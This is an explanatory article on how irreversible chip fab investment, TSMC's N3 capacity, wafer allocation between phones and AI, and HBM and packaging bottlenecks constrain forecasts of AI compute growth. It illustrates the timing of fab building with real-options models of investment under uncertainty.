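# How irreversible chip factory investment limits forecasts of frontier AI compute growth

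## How chip factories set the supply of AI compute

AI compute is the computing power that companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. Nearly all of it comes from AI accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs that carry out the vast number of multiplications a model needs. Nvidia and Google design these chips and pay a foundry, a company that manufactures other companies' designs, to make them. For advanced accelerators, the foundry is nearly always TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Foundries make chips on silicon discs in factories called fabs. An advanced fab costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build, so the number of accelerators on sale in any year depends heavily on what a handful of manufacturers chose to build years earlier.

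### From a budget to a finished accelerator

The chain starts with capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends in a year on buildings and equipment. In July 2026 TSMC raised its capex plan for the year to $60–64 billion, well above the $53.6 billion analysts had expected (S&P Global, 2026). According to AllMind's transcript of the earnings call, 70–80% of the budget goes to advanced manufacturing processes, about 10% to specialty processes, and the rest to packaging, testing, masks and other items.

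A fab's machinery costs more than its buildings. At the end of 2025, TSMC owned machinery that had cost NT$6.2 trillion (roughly $195 billion) and buildings that had cost NT$1.2 trillion, according to its *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements*. Another NT$1.5 trillion, or 41% of the book value of its property, plant and equipment, was in unfinished construction and equipment still being installed, none of which was producing chips yet.

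Once the tools run, they build up circuits layer by layer on 12-inch silicon wafers. The finest layers need an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tool, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node, and TSMC's recent nodes, from oldest to newest, are N5, N3, N2 and A14. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI's inputs, estimates that an N5 wafer sells for about $17,500 and an N3 wafer for about $20,000. It also estimates that each wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies, the small rectangles of silicon that hold the processors. Dividing TSMC's revenue by those prices gives about 3.4 million N3 and N5 wafers in 2025 across all customers.

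To become an accelerator, a processor die also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. HBM consists of stacked memory chips, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make in their own fabs. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, places the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. A shortage of either HBM or packaging limits accelerator output, even when processor dies are plentiful. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging was the tightest input from late 2024 to early 2025, when Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded packaging, and memory became the bottleneck during 2025. By the end of that year, HBM made up about two-thirds of the four companies' component spending.

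The last steps are quick by comparison. Epoch AI assumes about ten weeks between a finished processor wafer and the sale of the accelerator, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows another 1.5 to 6 months before the chip is working in a data center. Most accelerators go to hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data center companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. They use some of it themselves and rent out the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. A lab divides its share between research, serving customers and training, so a single training run gets only part of that share.

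### Flow, stock and the largest training run

Forecasters may use "AI compute" to mean any of three quantities, which grow at different speeds. The first two are usually measured in H100-equivalents. One Nvidia H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and analysts convert every other accelerator to that scale.

Compute flow is the computing power of the AI chips produced in a year, measured in practice by sales. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put its growth at about 2.5× per year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months. In 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for chips, the rate was roughly 6×. Fab capacity directly affects flow, but the two need not grow at the same rate. Flow is the number of wafers that go into AI chips, times the usable dies per wafer, times the computing power per die, and better designs raise computing power per die without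 a new fab.

Compute stock is the total computing power of all AI chips in service. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were operating if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3× per year since 2022.

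The stock of AI chips at the end of a year equals the stock at its start, plus the chips added during the year, minus those retired. A ceiling on fab output therefore limits the stock only gradually. The stock tripled in 2025, as buyers added about 13 million H100-equivalents. If sales then stayed at 13 million a year and nobody retired a chip, the stock would keep growing, but its annual growth rate would fall from 200% in 2025 to about 67% in 2026, 40% in 2027 and a little under 30% in 2028.

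Forecasts usually quote frontier training compute, the number of operations used to train the largest AI model of its time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe a 5× annual increase as a driver of recent advances. Epoch AI also estimates growth of 5× per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1× per year since 2010 for a wider set of notable models. As of mid-2026, the largest training run of publicly known size was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

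A training run's total compute is the number of chips times their peak speed, the fraction of that peak the run achieves, and the run's duration. A lab that runs 100,000 H100s for 100 days at a fifth of their peak 8-bit speed performs about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations. That is two-thirds of Grok 4's total, and it takes well under 1% of the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

Because the largest training run uses so little of the world's stock of AI compute, frontier training compute can grow faster than the stock for some time. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 10–15% of the operating total, and its compute had been growing about 4× per year. Epoch AI describes a case where the two leading labs start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their holdings every year while the stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half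 years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the chip industry does. A forecast of 5× annual growth in training compute is therefore compatible with much slower growth in chip output, but only until the leading labs have taken over the compute everyone else was using. How soon limited fab output constrains the largest models depends on how much compute others still hold.

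### Why the money does not come back

Fab spending is an irreversible investment because the owner cannot recover it if the project turns out badly. A lithography machine can only print chips, so the only possible buyers are other chipmakers, who usually have idle machines of their own when demand is weak. Much of the building's cost is in clean rooms and in power and mechanical systems that suit no other industry.

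Fabs also lose value as they age. TSMC writes off machinery over five years, clean rooms over ten and main plant structures over twenty. Tools can stay in use long after they are written off. In 2025 the company earned NT$225 billion from 28-nanometer wafers, a technology more than a decade old, compared with NT$794 billion from 3-nanometer wafers. An aging fab remains useful, but it moves to cheaper products, and newer lines earn the premium that justified its original price.

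Resale recovers very little of a chipmaker's investment. In 2025 TSMC disposed of or retired assets that originally cost NT$58 billion, and it received NT$0.8 billion from sales of property, plant and equipment. Most of those assets were old, and their remaining book value was only about NT$2.8 billion, so the comparison exaggerates what the owner of a new fab would lose. Still, the figures suggest that a chipmaker cannot count on resale to recover the money from a bad investment.

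### What an empty fab does to profit

A foundry deducts the cost of its tools and buildings from income year by year, as depreciation. This charge is the same whether the machines are busy or idle, so utilization, the share of a fab's capacity in use, has a large effect on profit. The table shows a hypothetical foundry that could earn $10 billion a year at full capacity.

| Billions of dollars | 95% utilization | 65% utilization |
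|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 9.50 | 6.50 |
| Depreciation | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Staff, maintenance and power | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Silicon, chemicals and other materials | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Total cost | 5.45 | 5.15 |
| Profit | 4.05 | 1.35 |

Revenue falls by 32% but costs fall by less than 6%, so two-thirds of the profit disappears. The materials for an extra wafer cost this foundry only about a tenth of the wafer's normal price, so management has good reason to offer discounts to fill idle lines. If competition pushes all prices down by 20% while utilization stays at 65%, profit falls further, to $0.05 billion.

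TSMC warns investors in its *2024 Annual Report* that fab costs are largely fixed and generally do not fall when utilization drops. Conversely, management said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that slightly higher utilization had helped raise gross margin to 67.7%.

TSMC is less fragile than the invented foundry. Depreciation made up 42% of TSMC's cost of revenue in 2025 (49% in 2024), and employee pay and benefits another 15%. *TSMC Risk*, from the business newsletter Stratechery, therefore goes too far for TSMC when it argues that nearly all of a foundry's costs are capex. If those two costs stayed fixed, every other production cost shrank with output, and volume fell by the same proportion as at the invented foundry, TSMC's 2025 gross profit would drop by about 44%, from NT$2.3 trillion to NT$1.3 trillion. The company would still be comfortably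 profitable.

TSMC could survive one bad year at its existing fabs. The danger is expanding just before a bad year, because the equipment now being installed will add depreciation and a glut would lower prices at the same time. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, was referring to this kind of mistake when he said that investing $52–56 billion in 2026 without enough care would be a "big disaster".

### How far supply responds to money

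Supply is elastic if it grows readily when buyers offer more money, and inelastic if it does not. Economists measure elasticity as the percentage rise in quantity supplied that follows a 1% rise in price. The elasticity of chip supply depends mostly on how long buyers can wait.

Total output of advanced wafers is close to fixed over one year, because a fab begun today will not be selling chips within that time. Wei said that the 2026 budget would contribute "almost none" to that year's supply. But the supply of wafers for AI is more flexible than the total, because AI companies can outbid other customers. The four large designers used only about 11% of leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, and phones, PCs and networking chips took much of the rest. Doubling that share to 22% would double the wafers going into accelerators and leave other users with about an eighth fewer. Outbidding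 does less to increase AI's supply of HBM and CoWoS, which already go almost entirely to AI, and it will do less for wafers as AI's share rises.

A new fab can go from decision to output in three years, so over that period higher prices can increase total wafer output if the owner believes the prices will last. Over ten years, nearly everything can adjust. Manufacturers can build several rounds of fabs, toolmakers can enlarge their own factories, and a weaker foundry has time to become a real competitor. Supply is then fairly elastic, provided that somebody is willing to take the risk. Forecasts made in late 2026 for the years to 2030 fall between the three-year and ten-year cases, and neither fits well.

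Some forecasters assume that chip supply will follow AI spending. Consistent with this view, Bengio and colleagues report that training compute could keep growing at current rates until around 2030 without a fundamental bottleneck in chip manufacturing. Other forecasters hold that past investment decisions cap supply for years, which is why Stratechery calls TSMC a brake on the AI buildout.

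## What can be added within a year and what takes several

TSMC can supply more AI chips by building new fabs, which takes years, or by changing what its existing fabs make and how intensively they run, which takes months. Each change at existing fabs has a limit, and in 2026 TSMC was pursuing all of them at once. The supply of AI chips in 2027 depends mostly on how much these changes add.

### From an empty site to a full fab

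Wei usually tells analysts that a fab takes two to three years to build. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he said it takes another one to two years to ramp up, which means raising output from the first saleable wafers to full capacity. A fab that TSMC commits to today would therefore reach full output in three to five years. A new process node takes longer because TSMC also has to develop the technology. In July 2026, TSMC estimated that it takes five to seven years to develop a node such as A14, build the capacity and ramp it up.

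TSMC's Arizona site gives a rough idea of the stages of building a fab, because its fabs are at different points. Land and permits come first. In January 2026, on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company was applying for permits for a fourth Arizona fab and a first packaging plant. It had also just bought a second large plot nearby. Land costs little compared with a fab, so buying it early is an inexpensive way to shorten a later project.

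The next step is the building and its cleanroom, the filtered-air space that houses the tools. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) write in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that TSMC cannot simply add N3 production because it lacks cleanroom space. They expected TSMC to fall short of demand for the next two years. TSMC plans tool purchases with suppliers well in advance, so ordering overlaps with construction. Wei said in April that the company was trying to speed up both.

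Installing and qualifying the tools can take more than a year after the building is finished. TSMC had finished the building of its second Arizona fab by January 2026, was still installing equipment in October, and plans volume production for the third quarter of 2027, at least 17 months after the building was finished. TSMC may have spent some of that time waiting for tools. During qualification, engineers run test wafers and adjust the process until enough of the chips work. A new node also goes through "risk production", in which the foundry makes early wafers before the process is fully proven. TSMC plans risk production of its A14 node for 2027 and volume production for 2028.

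TSMC's newest node, N2, is ramping up gradually. It entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025 and brought in 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, according to the Chinese-language transcript of the October call in 张's *台积电法说会* ("TSMC earnings call"). TSMC expects its annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. N3, which entered volume production in late 2022, also ramped up gradually. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that TSMC shipped only about 72,000 N3 wafers in the first quarter of 2024, compared with 400,000 in the last quarter of 2025. A node's ramp lasts longer than a single fab's because it covers several fabs and varies with phone makers' launch seasons.

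### The new N3 fabs

N3 (3-nanometer) capacity matters most for AI in these years because the main accelerator families are all moving to it. Chiam and colleagues list Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3, along with the processors and networking chips used with them.

TSMC does not normally add capacity to a node that has reached its target. In April 2026 it made an exception for N3, announcing three more fabs, and in October it announced a fourth. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) and the October transcript give the same schedule.

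| N3 fab | Status in October 2026 | Planned volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first new fab | Under construction | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Building complete, tools going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second new fab | Newly announced | First half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto (Japan), second fab | Under construction | 2028 |

These dates say little about volume. Evertiq notes that neither TSMC nor the city of Tainan has disclosed the capacity of the newest fab.

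Some of the dates also look too early for a two-to-three-year build. TSMC announced the second new Tainan fab on 15 October 2026 and plans to start production there about 15 to 20 months later. For the first, the gap was roughly 9 to 14 months. Most likely, TSMC announces a fab some time after committing to it, or builds on a site it has already prepared. It may also build faster in Taiwan than Wei's rule of thumb suggests. In the first two cases, measuring from the announcement overestimates how quickly TSMC can respond to demand.

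A chipmaker can also change which process node a fab will use until the tools are installed. In January 2026, TSMC had already started building the Kumamoto fab, but Wei said that its technology and schedule would depend on customers' needs and market conditions. By April, the company had chosen N3.

TSMC has essentially decided its supply for 2027. Wei said in January that the 2026 budget would add "a little bit" to supply in 2027 and that its real effect would come in 2028 and 2029. Two N3 fabs open in 2027, but if they take one to two years to ramp, much of their output will arrive in 2028 or later. TSMC has also chosen most of the fabs that will matter for supply in 2028, although it can still install tools faster, and the October announcement suggests it can add another fab where a site is ready.

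Supply in 2029 is less fixed. By Wei's figures, a fab that TSMC committed to in December 2026 would start production between late 2028 and late 2029 and reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031.

### More output from existing fabs

TSMC is converting N5 tools in Tainan to make N3 wafers. This avoids the wait for a new building, but the converted lines no longer make N5. Some of the lost N5 wafers could have gone into AI chips, since Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use a version of N5, and Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell than Rubin chips in 2026. Conversion therefore adds less to AI supply than the increase in N3 wafers implies, and the gain comes from newer designs that do more computing per wafer.

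TSMC also has a commercial reason for conversion. In *TSMC to Elon Musk*, Nenni (2026) argues that TSMC is right to focus on N3, where it has higher margins and no rival, now that Samsung has reportedly fixed the yield problems of its competing 5- and 4-nanometer processes. He adds that customers can move an N5 design to TSMC's N3 more easily than to Samsung's 4-nanometer process.

TSMC is also trying to get more wafers from each line. Wei called a 1% or 2% productivity gain from using AI in its fabs "free". Another method is to have fabs with spare tools process some of a wafer's layers, which frees N3 tools for the layers that only they can do. Chiam and colleagues expected these efforts to push N3 utilization above 100% of rated capacity in the second half of 2026.

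The combined effect looks larger than one would expect from the separate measures. N3 brought in 28% of wafer revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025, when TSMC's total revenue was $33.7 billion, and 33% in the third quarter of 2026, when the total was $46.7 billion. Applying those shares to total revenue gives growth of about 63% in three quarters, before any of the four fabs in the table had opened. Higher prices account for some of this growth, but it is impossible to tell how much from revenue alone. N5 revenue also rose, by about 11% on the same calculation, so TSMC did not get the increase just by moving sales from N5 to N3. This is some of the better evidence that supply can respond quickly, and it fits poorly with the view in March that TSMC had little chance of adding N3 capacity that year.

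Packaging has expanded faster than wafer production. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, but industry estimates collected by Epoch AI rose nearly fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. The estimates for the end of 2026 are 90,000–110,000. These wafers carry the finished packages, so they are not comparable with N3 wafers. Chip designers can also use other companies for packaging. Nvidia has used Amkor for some of its H200 accelerators, and Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's EMIB packaging to different degrees.

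Even so, packaging is still a constraint. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues described it as tight but easing. By July Wei was telling analysts that TSMC's packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", and he welcomed competitors' alternatives. One possible reason is that TSMC plans its packaging around expected N3 output, according to the March analysis, and so has little to spare if N3 output exceeds the plan. TSMC also intends to close a 6-inch and an 8-inch fab and use the space to support leading-edge products.

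### Wafers from phones and PCs

The remaining quick option is to give AI a larger share of the wafers. How much this can add depends on how much of each input AI already uses, which varies widely. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers.

Epoch AI's later quarterly dataset gives a similar figure for logic, about 11% across 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI puts the four companies' share of CoWoS capacity at 80–85% after TSMC expanded that capacity, and finds that they took nearly all HBM in the second half of 2025. Nvidia's own share of HBM rose from roughly 45% to over 75% in two years. AI companies could still gain much more supply by outbidding other users only for logic wafers.

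In Chiam and colleagues' model, AI accounts for just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures are not a continuation of Epoch AI's 11%, because the two sources measure different things.

| | Epoch AI | Chiam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 and 2025 | 2026 and 2027 |
| Counted as AI | Accelerators from four designers | Accelerators, the CPUs that work with them, and networking chips |
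| Share of what | All 3–5 nm wafers worldwide | TSMC's N3 wafers |
| Result | About 11% | Just under 60%, then 86% |

By a rough conversion to Epoch AI's basis, AI's share of advanced wafers probably doubled or somewhat more in 2026, a big increase but much smaller than a jump from 11% to 60%. SemiAnalysis, which Epoch AI quotes as a cross-check, estimates that TSMC shipped about 385,000 N3 wafers in the last quarter of 2025. If output stayed at that rate, TSMC would ship about 1.5 million in 2026, and AI's 60% would be about 0.9 million. TSMC also made roughly 2.2 million N5 wafers in 2025, so AI's N3 wafers would be about a quarter of the total for the two nodes. Adding Blackwell would raise that share, and leaving out CPUs and networking chips would lower it.

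Phones are the obvious source of more N3 wafers for AI. Chiam and colleagues count 437,000 N3 wafers going into phones in 2026. Moving 5% of those to AI would allow about 0.1 million more Rubin GPUs or 0.3 million more TPU v7s. Moving 25%, or 109,000 wafers, which they treat as an extreme case, would allow about 0.7 million more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs. Even that is only about an eighth of what AI was already using on N3 by the rough count above, and each extra accelerator would still need HBM and packaging.

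It is also unclear whether phone makers will give up many wafers. Chiam and colleagues expected rising memory prices to turn modest growth in phone sales into a decline of more than 10% and lead phone makers to cut their orders. Wei answered in April that the phones TSMC supplies are mostly expensive models, which were still selling well. TSMC's revenue so far fits his account better. Its quarterly revenue from phone chips fell by about $1 billion between the fourth quarter of 2025, usually a strong quarter for phones, and the third quarter of 2026. Over the same period, quarterly revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI, rose by about $13 billion, so very little of that increase can have come from wafers that phone makers gave up.

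Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a kingmaker that gives AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics, but Wei says the company does not "play favorites". The result may be much the same in practice, since an AI company that will pay more and commit for longer is an attractive customer under either policy.

### A source of growth that runs out

AI chip production grew very quickly in 2023 and 2024, even though TSMC was wary after a slump in demand for phones and PCs and kept its capital spending below its earlier peak. Its spending didn't pass that peak until 2025. Production could still grow because AI used so few of the world's advanced wafers that its share could double without anyone building a fab for it.

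Epoch AI's estimates imply that TSMC's combined output of N3 and N5 wafers rose by about half, from 2.2 million in 2024 to 3.4 million in 2025. The true increase was probably smaller, because the method assumes constant wafer prices. AI's share of these wafers barely changed, so AI companies' supply grew roughly in line with the total as TSMC filled fabs it had largely paid for in earlier years. Compute flow grew about 2.5× a year over this period, and the part that extra wafers cannot explain came mostly from chips that do more computing per wafer.

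Both of these reserves are shrinking. TSMC's advanced fabs are now full, and AI's share of N3 is approaching its maximum. If total output stays the same and AI uses a share *s* of the wafers, its wafer supply can grow by a factor of at most 1/*s*. This limit is about 9 at a share of 11%, 1.7 at 60%, and less than 1.2 at 86%.

Suppose that TSMC's N3 output rises by 20% a year (an invented figure, since TSMC does not publish the real one). With the shares that Chiam and colleagues forecast, the number of N3 wafers used for AI would grow by about 72% in 2027. In 2028 it could grow by at most 40%, and only if all phone and PC chips moved off the node. After that it could grow no faster than total N3 output, 20% a year.

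Growth can still be fast when it is limited by new capacity. HBM and CoWoS were already limited in this way by 2025, yet CoWoS packaging capacity almost doubled that year. TSMC can expand packaging much faster than it can build a leading-edge fab. Better chip designs will also keep adding computing power to each wafer.

AI companies can also turn to N2. AMD already plans to use it for the main compute dies of its MI400 accelerators, and Chiam and colleagues expect AI demand in general to move to N2 after N3. Phone makers and PC chip designers will hold a good part of N2's capacity at first, so AI companies can try to outbid them there as well. Competition will be stronger than it was on N3, because the N3 wafer shortage is pushing phone makers to N2 sooner than they had planned.

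## Why a chipmaker gains by waiting

As AI companies run out of wafers to take from phone and PC makers, the supply of AI chips depends more on new fabs, and therefore on when chipmakers decide to build them. Business schools teach the net present value (NPV) rule for such decisions. Under this rule, a firm estimates a project's future profits, discounts them to present value, and invests if the total exceeds the project's cost.

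From 1980 on, several economists showed that this rule fails when a firm can delay an investment but cannot recover the money once it is spent. Such a firm holds a real option, which is the right but not the obligation to invest later. Building now uses up that option, so the option's value is part of the cost of building.

### A fab worth $40 billion or $8 billion

Suppose a fab costs $20 billion. In a year, all its future profits will be worth $40 billion if demand for AI chips holds up and $8 billion if it does not, with equal odds. The discount rate is 10%, and for simplicity the owner can build the fab instantly.

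The fab's expected value in a year is $24 billion, or 24/1.1 = $21.8 billion in today's money. Building now therefore has a net present value (NPV) of 21.8 − 20 = $1.8 billion. Since this is positive, an owner following the NPV rule would build now.

If the owner waits, it will build only in the good case, paying $20 billion for a fab worth $40 billion. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 20/1.1 = $9.1 billion, which is $7.3 billion more than building now. These figures leave out the first year's profit, which the owner loses by waiting. Building now is better only if that profit has a present value above $7.3 billion, more than a third of the fab's cost.

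Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, uses a similar example that includes the first year's revenue. A factory costs $800 and earns $100 at once, then either $150 or $50 a year forever. Net of its cost, building now is worth $300 and waiting is worth $386. Waiting is better unless the factory costs less than $642, at which point the factory is worth 1.7 times its cost. Even if the firm removes all of its price risk by selling futures contracts, building now is still worth only $300, so the firm waits. The gain from waiting comes from avoiding a bad purchase, so even a firm that does not mind risk would benefit from it.

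*Real Options at Bell Canada* (Boyer and Gravel, 2003) notes that the NPV rule is adequate if a firm can recover its investment at little cost or must invest now or never. If the fab's owner could resell it for the full $20 billion in the bad case, the advantage of waiting would shrink from $7.3 billion to $1.8 billion. Resale recovers little of a real fab's cost, so this exception rarely applies to chipmakers.

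Waiting can be worth more than investing even after prices rise. Boyer and Gravel describe a $1.6 billion investment to make a product whose price can rise or fall by half in each of the next two years. Investing immediately is worth $60 million, while waiting is worth $441 million. If the price rises in the first year, investing then is worth $890 million, but waiting another year is worth $970 million because the price could still fall back.

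### Why only the bad outcome matters

The $7.3 billion advantage of waiting has two parts. The owner keeps its $20 billion for another year, which saves $1.8 billion in interest. (Building now is also worth $1.8 billion, by coincidence.) The owner also avoids a 50% chance of spending $20 billion on a fab worth $8 billion. That mistake would cost $12 billion, so avoiding it is worth 0.5 × 12/1.1 = $5.5 billion today.

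The $40 billion does not appear in either part because, in the good case, the owner ends up with the same fab whether it builds early or late. The size of the boom therefore does not affect which choice is better. The table changes one outcome at a time and keeps the odds equal.

| Good / bad outcome ($ billions) | Build now | Wait | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 8 | 1.8 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
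| 80 / 8 | 20.0 | 27.3 | 7.3 |
| 40 / 0 | −1.8 | 9.1 | 10.9 |
| 40 / 16 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 3.6 |

Doubling the good outcome makes the fab look like a superb investment, but the owner still gains exactly as much by waiting.

According to Ben Bernanke's 1980 working paper *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, published in 1983, a firm should invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the investment will turn out to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. Economists call this the bad news principle.

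The principle applies to the size of the good outcome, not its probability. If the probability of the good case rises from 50% to 90%, the advantage of waiting falls from $7.3 billion to $2.9 billion, because the bad case is less likely. A chipmaker therefore has reason to build sooner if there is evidence that a collapse is unlikely, or if a customer promises to share the loss. A forecast that the AI market could be twice as big as expected is not a reason to build sooner if the risk of a collapse is unchanged.

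The gain from waiting also depends on what the owner learns. If the odds were still 50–50 after a year, the owner would gain only the interest. Bernanke argues that across whole economies, uncertainty likewise holds back investment only when people expect to learn more soon.

His example is an economy in which a cartel has just raised the price of energy. Investors can build machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, but they don't know whether the cartel will last. They may stop building altogether for a while, even though either machine would always earn something and idle money earns nothing, because they could never move their money out of the wrong machine. Once the cartel has lasted long enough to convince them, they invest all their savings at once. Chipmakers who are unsure whether an AI boom will last could likewise pause and then build in a rush.

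Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, proves that the principle extends from a single good or bad year to a firm whose profit rises or falls every period indefinitely. The profit level that triggers investment stays the same when the possible profits above it change. A price ceiling above the trigger therefore doesn't delay investment, even though it makes the project less valuable. Maoz credits this result to Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 textbook on investment under uncertainty.

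### How far value must exceed cost

A real chipmaker never reaches a date when all the uncertainty is gone. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, which they published in 1986, therefore let a project's value change at random all the time. They assume geometric Brownian motion, a process that analysts often use for share prices:

dV = αV dt + σV dz

In this equation:

- V is the value of the finished project today, and dV is its change over a short time dt.
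- α is the expected growth rate of V per year.
- σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in V.
- dz is a random shock with an average of zero and a variance of dt.

Percentage changes in value are thus independent of past changes, and the range of possible values widens as one looks further ahead.

The owner can pay I at any time to receive a project worth V. McDonald and Siegel suppose that the owner waits until V reaches a trigger C. A higher trigger brings a larger gain, C − I, but usually takes longer to reach. They show that, on average, the delay multiplies the gain by (V/C)ᵝ, where β is a number greater than 1, so the option is worth (C − I) × (V/C)ᵝ.

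Take a fab that costs $20 billion and is worth exactly $20 billion today, with β equal to 2. Under the NPV rule, the project is worth nothing. With a trigger of $30 billion, however, the right to build is worth 10 × (20/30)² = $4.4 billion. It is worth $5.0 billion with a trigger of $40 billion and $4.8 billion with a trigger of $50 billion. The best trigger, V*, is $40 billion, and in general it satisfies

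V*/I = β/(β − 1)

This ratio is the investment threshold, the multiple of its cost that a project must be worth before building now beats waiting. Pindyck's survey gives the formula for β:

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}

Here r is the risk-free interest rate. The payout rate, δ, is the finished project's yearly profit as a share of its value. The owner gives up this profit by waiting. Investors in the project receive the profit plus any growth in its value, so δ equals the total return they require, μ, minus the growth rate, α.

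Pindyck sets both r and δ at 4%, which removes the (r − δ) terms. At 20% volatility, σ² is 0.04, so β = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2 and the threshold is 2. At 40% volatility, σ² is 0.16, β is about 1.37 and the threshold is about 3.7. A fab that costs $20 billion would have to be worth $40 billion in the first case and about $75 billion in the second to justify building it now.

These volatilities are not extreme. McDonald and Siegel put the volatility of the whole stock market at 20% a year, and Pindyck regards 20–30% as conservative for many projects. But the thresholds also depend heavily on other inputs, especially what the owner loses by waiting. With a 2% interest rate and 20% volatility, McDonald and Siegel calculate a threshold of 2.62 for a project whose value has no expected growth. The threshold falls to 1.36 if the value is expected to shrink by 5% a year, and to 1.08 if it is expected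 to shrink by 25% a year, at which point the option to wait hardly matters and the NPV rule is nearly right.

### What faster growth in demand does

Faster expected growth raises both the threshold and the value of the fab, because a given profit today then implies larger profits later. The higher threshold alone would lead a chipmaker to build later in a booming market, but the higher value works against that delay. In the model, the fab's value V equals the current yearly profit divided by δ. The next table applies the formula to a $20 billion fab, with an interest rate of 4%, volatility of 20% and a required return of 10%.

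| Expected growth | δ | Threshold | Profit needed under the NPV rule | Profit needed with the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 8% | 1.4 | $1.6 billion a year | $2.2 billion a year |
| 6% a year | 4% | 2.0 | $0.8 billion a year | $1.6 billion a year |
| 8% a year | 2% | 3.4 | $0.4 billion a year | $1.4 billion a year |

An owner that expects faster growth will build at a smaller current profit. Pindyck gets the same result from a fuller model in which the owner can shut the factory whenever the price falls below running costs.

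Higher expected growth lowers the profit needed to justify building a factory, but by much less than the net present value (NPV) rule implies. As expected growth rises from 2% to 8%, the profit needed falls by three-quarters under the NPV rule, but by less than 40% once the owner counts the value of the option to wait. A forecaster who assumes that chipmakers follow the NPV rule will therefore overestimate how much a better outlook for AI speeds up construction.

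The formula also fails if growth is too fast. In this example, an owner that expected the value to grow at 10% or more forever would never build, because it would always expect waiting to return at least as much as investors require. No market grows that fast forever, but demand for AI chips has grown far faster in recent years. A chipmaker therefore has to guess when growth will slow and how sharply, and a model with one constant growth rate doesn't account for that slowdown.

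### How much capacity to build

A chipmaker decides both when to add capacity and how much to add. *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm* (Pindyck 1986, published in a journal in 1988) treats each small increment of capacity as a separate option. The firm in its model has some monopoly power and faces the demand curve P = θ − γQ, where P is the price, Q is output, and γ is the amount by which each extra unit of output lowers the price. The strength of demand, θ, follows geometric Brownian motion.

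In his numerical example, each unit of capacity costs 10, lasts forever and can make one unit of output per period. The interest and payout rates are both 5%, γ is 0.5, and running costs are zero. When θ is 2, the best capacity is as follows.

| Volatility of demand | Best capacity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 |
| 10% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.15 |

If the firm could sell unwanted capacity for what it paid, it would hold 1.5 units at any level of volatility. Because the investment is irreversible, it holds less than half that amount at 20% volatility and one-tenth at 40%.

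Volatility makes an extra unit of capacity more valuable, because the firm can use it in a boom and leave it idle in a slump. If the firm considered only this effect, it would build 2.3 units at 20% volatility. But volatility raises the value of waiting by even more, so on balance the firm builds less.

Pindyck's model also explains why a chipmaker with full fabs may decline to build another. With one unit of capacity, the firm runs at full output whenever the demand parameter θ is at least 1. If demand were certain, it would add capacity once θ passed 1.5, when the price is 1.0. At 20% volatility, it waits until θ reaches 2.45 and the price is 1.95. TSMC's advanced fabs were full in 2026, but by this reasoning that alone does not show that TSMC should have been building more.

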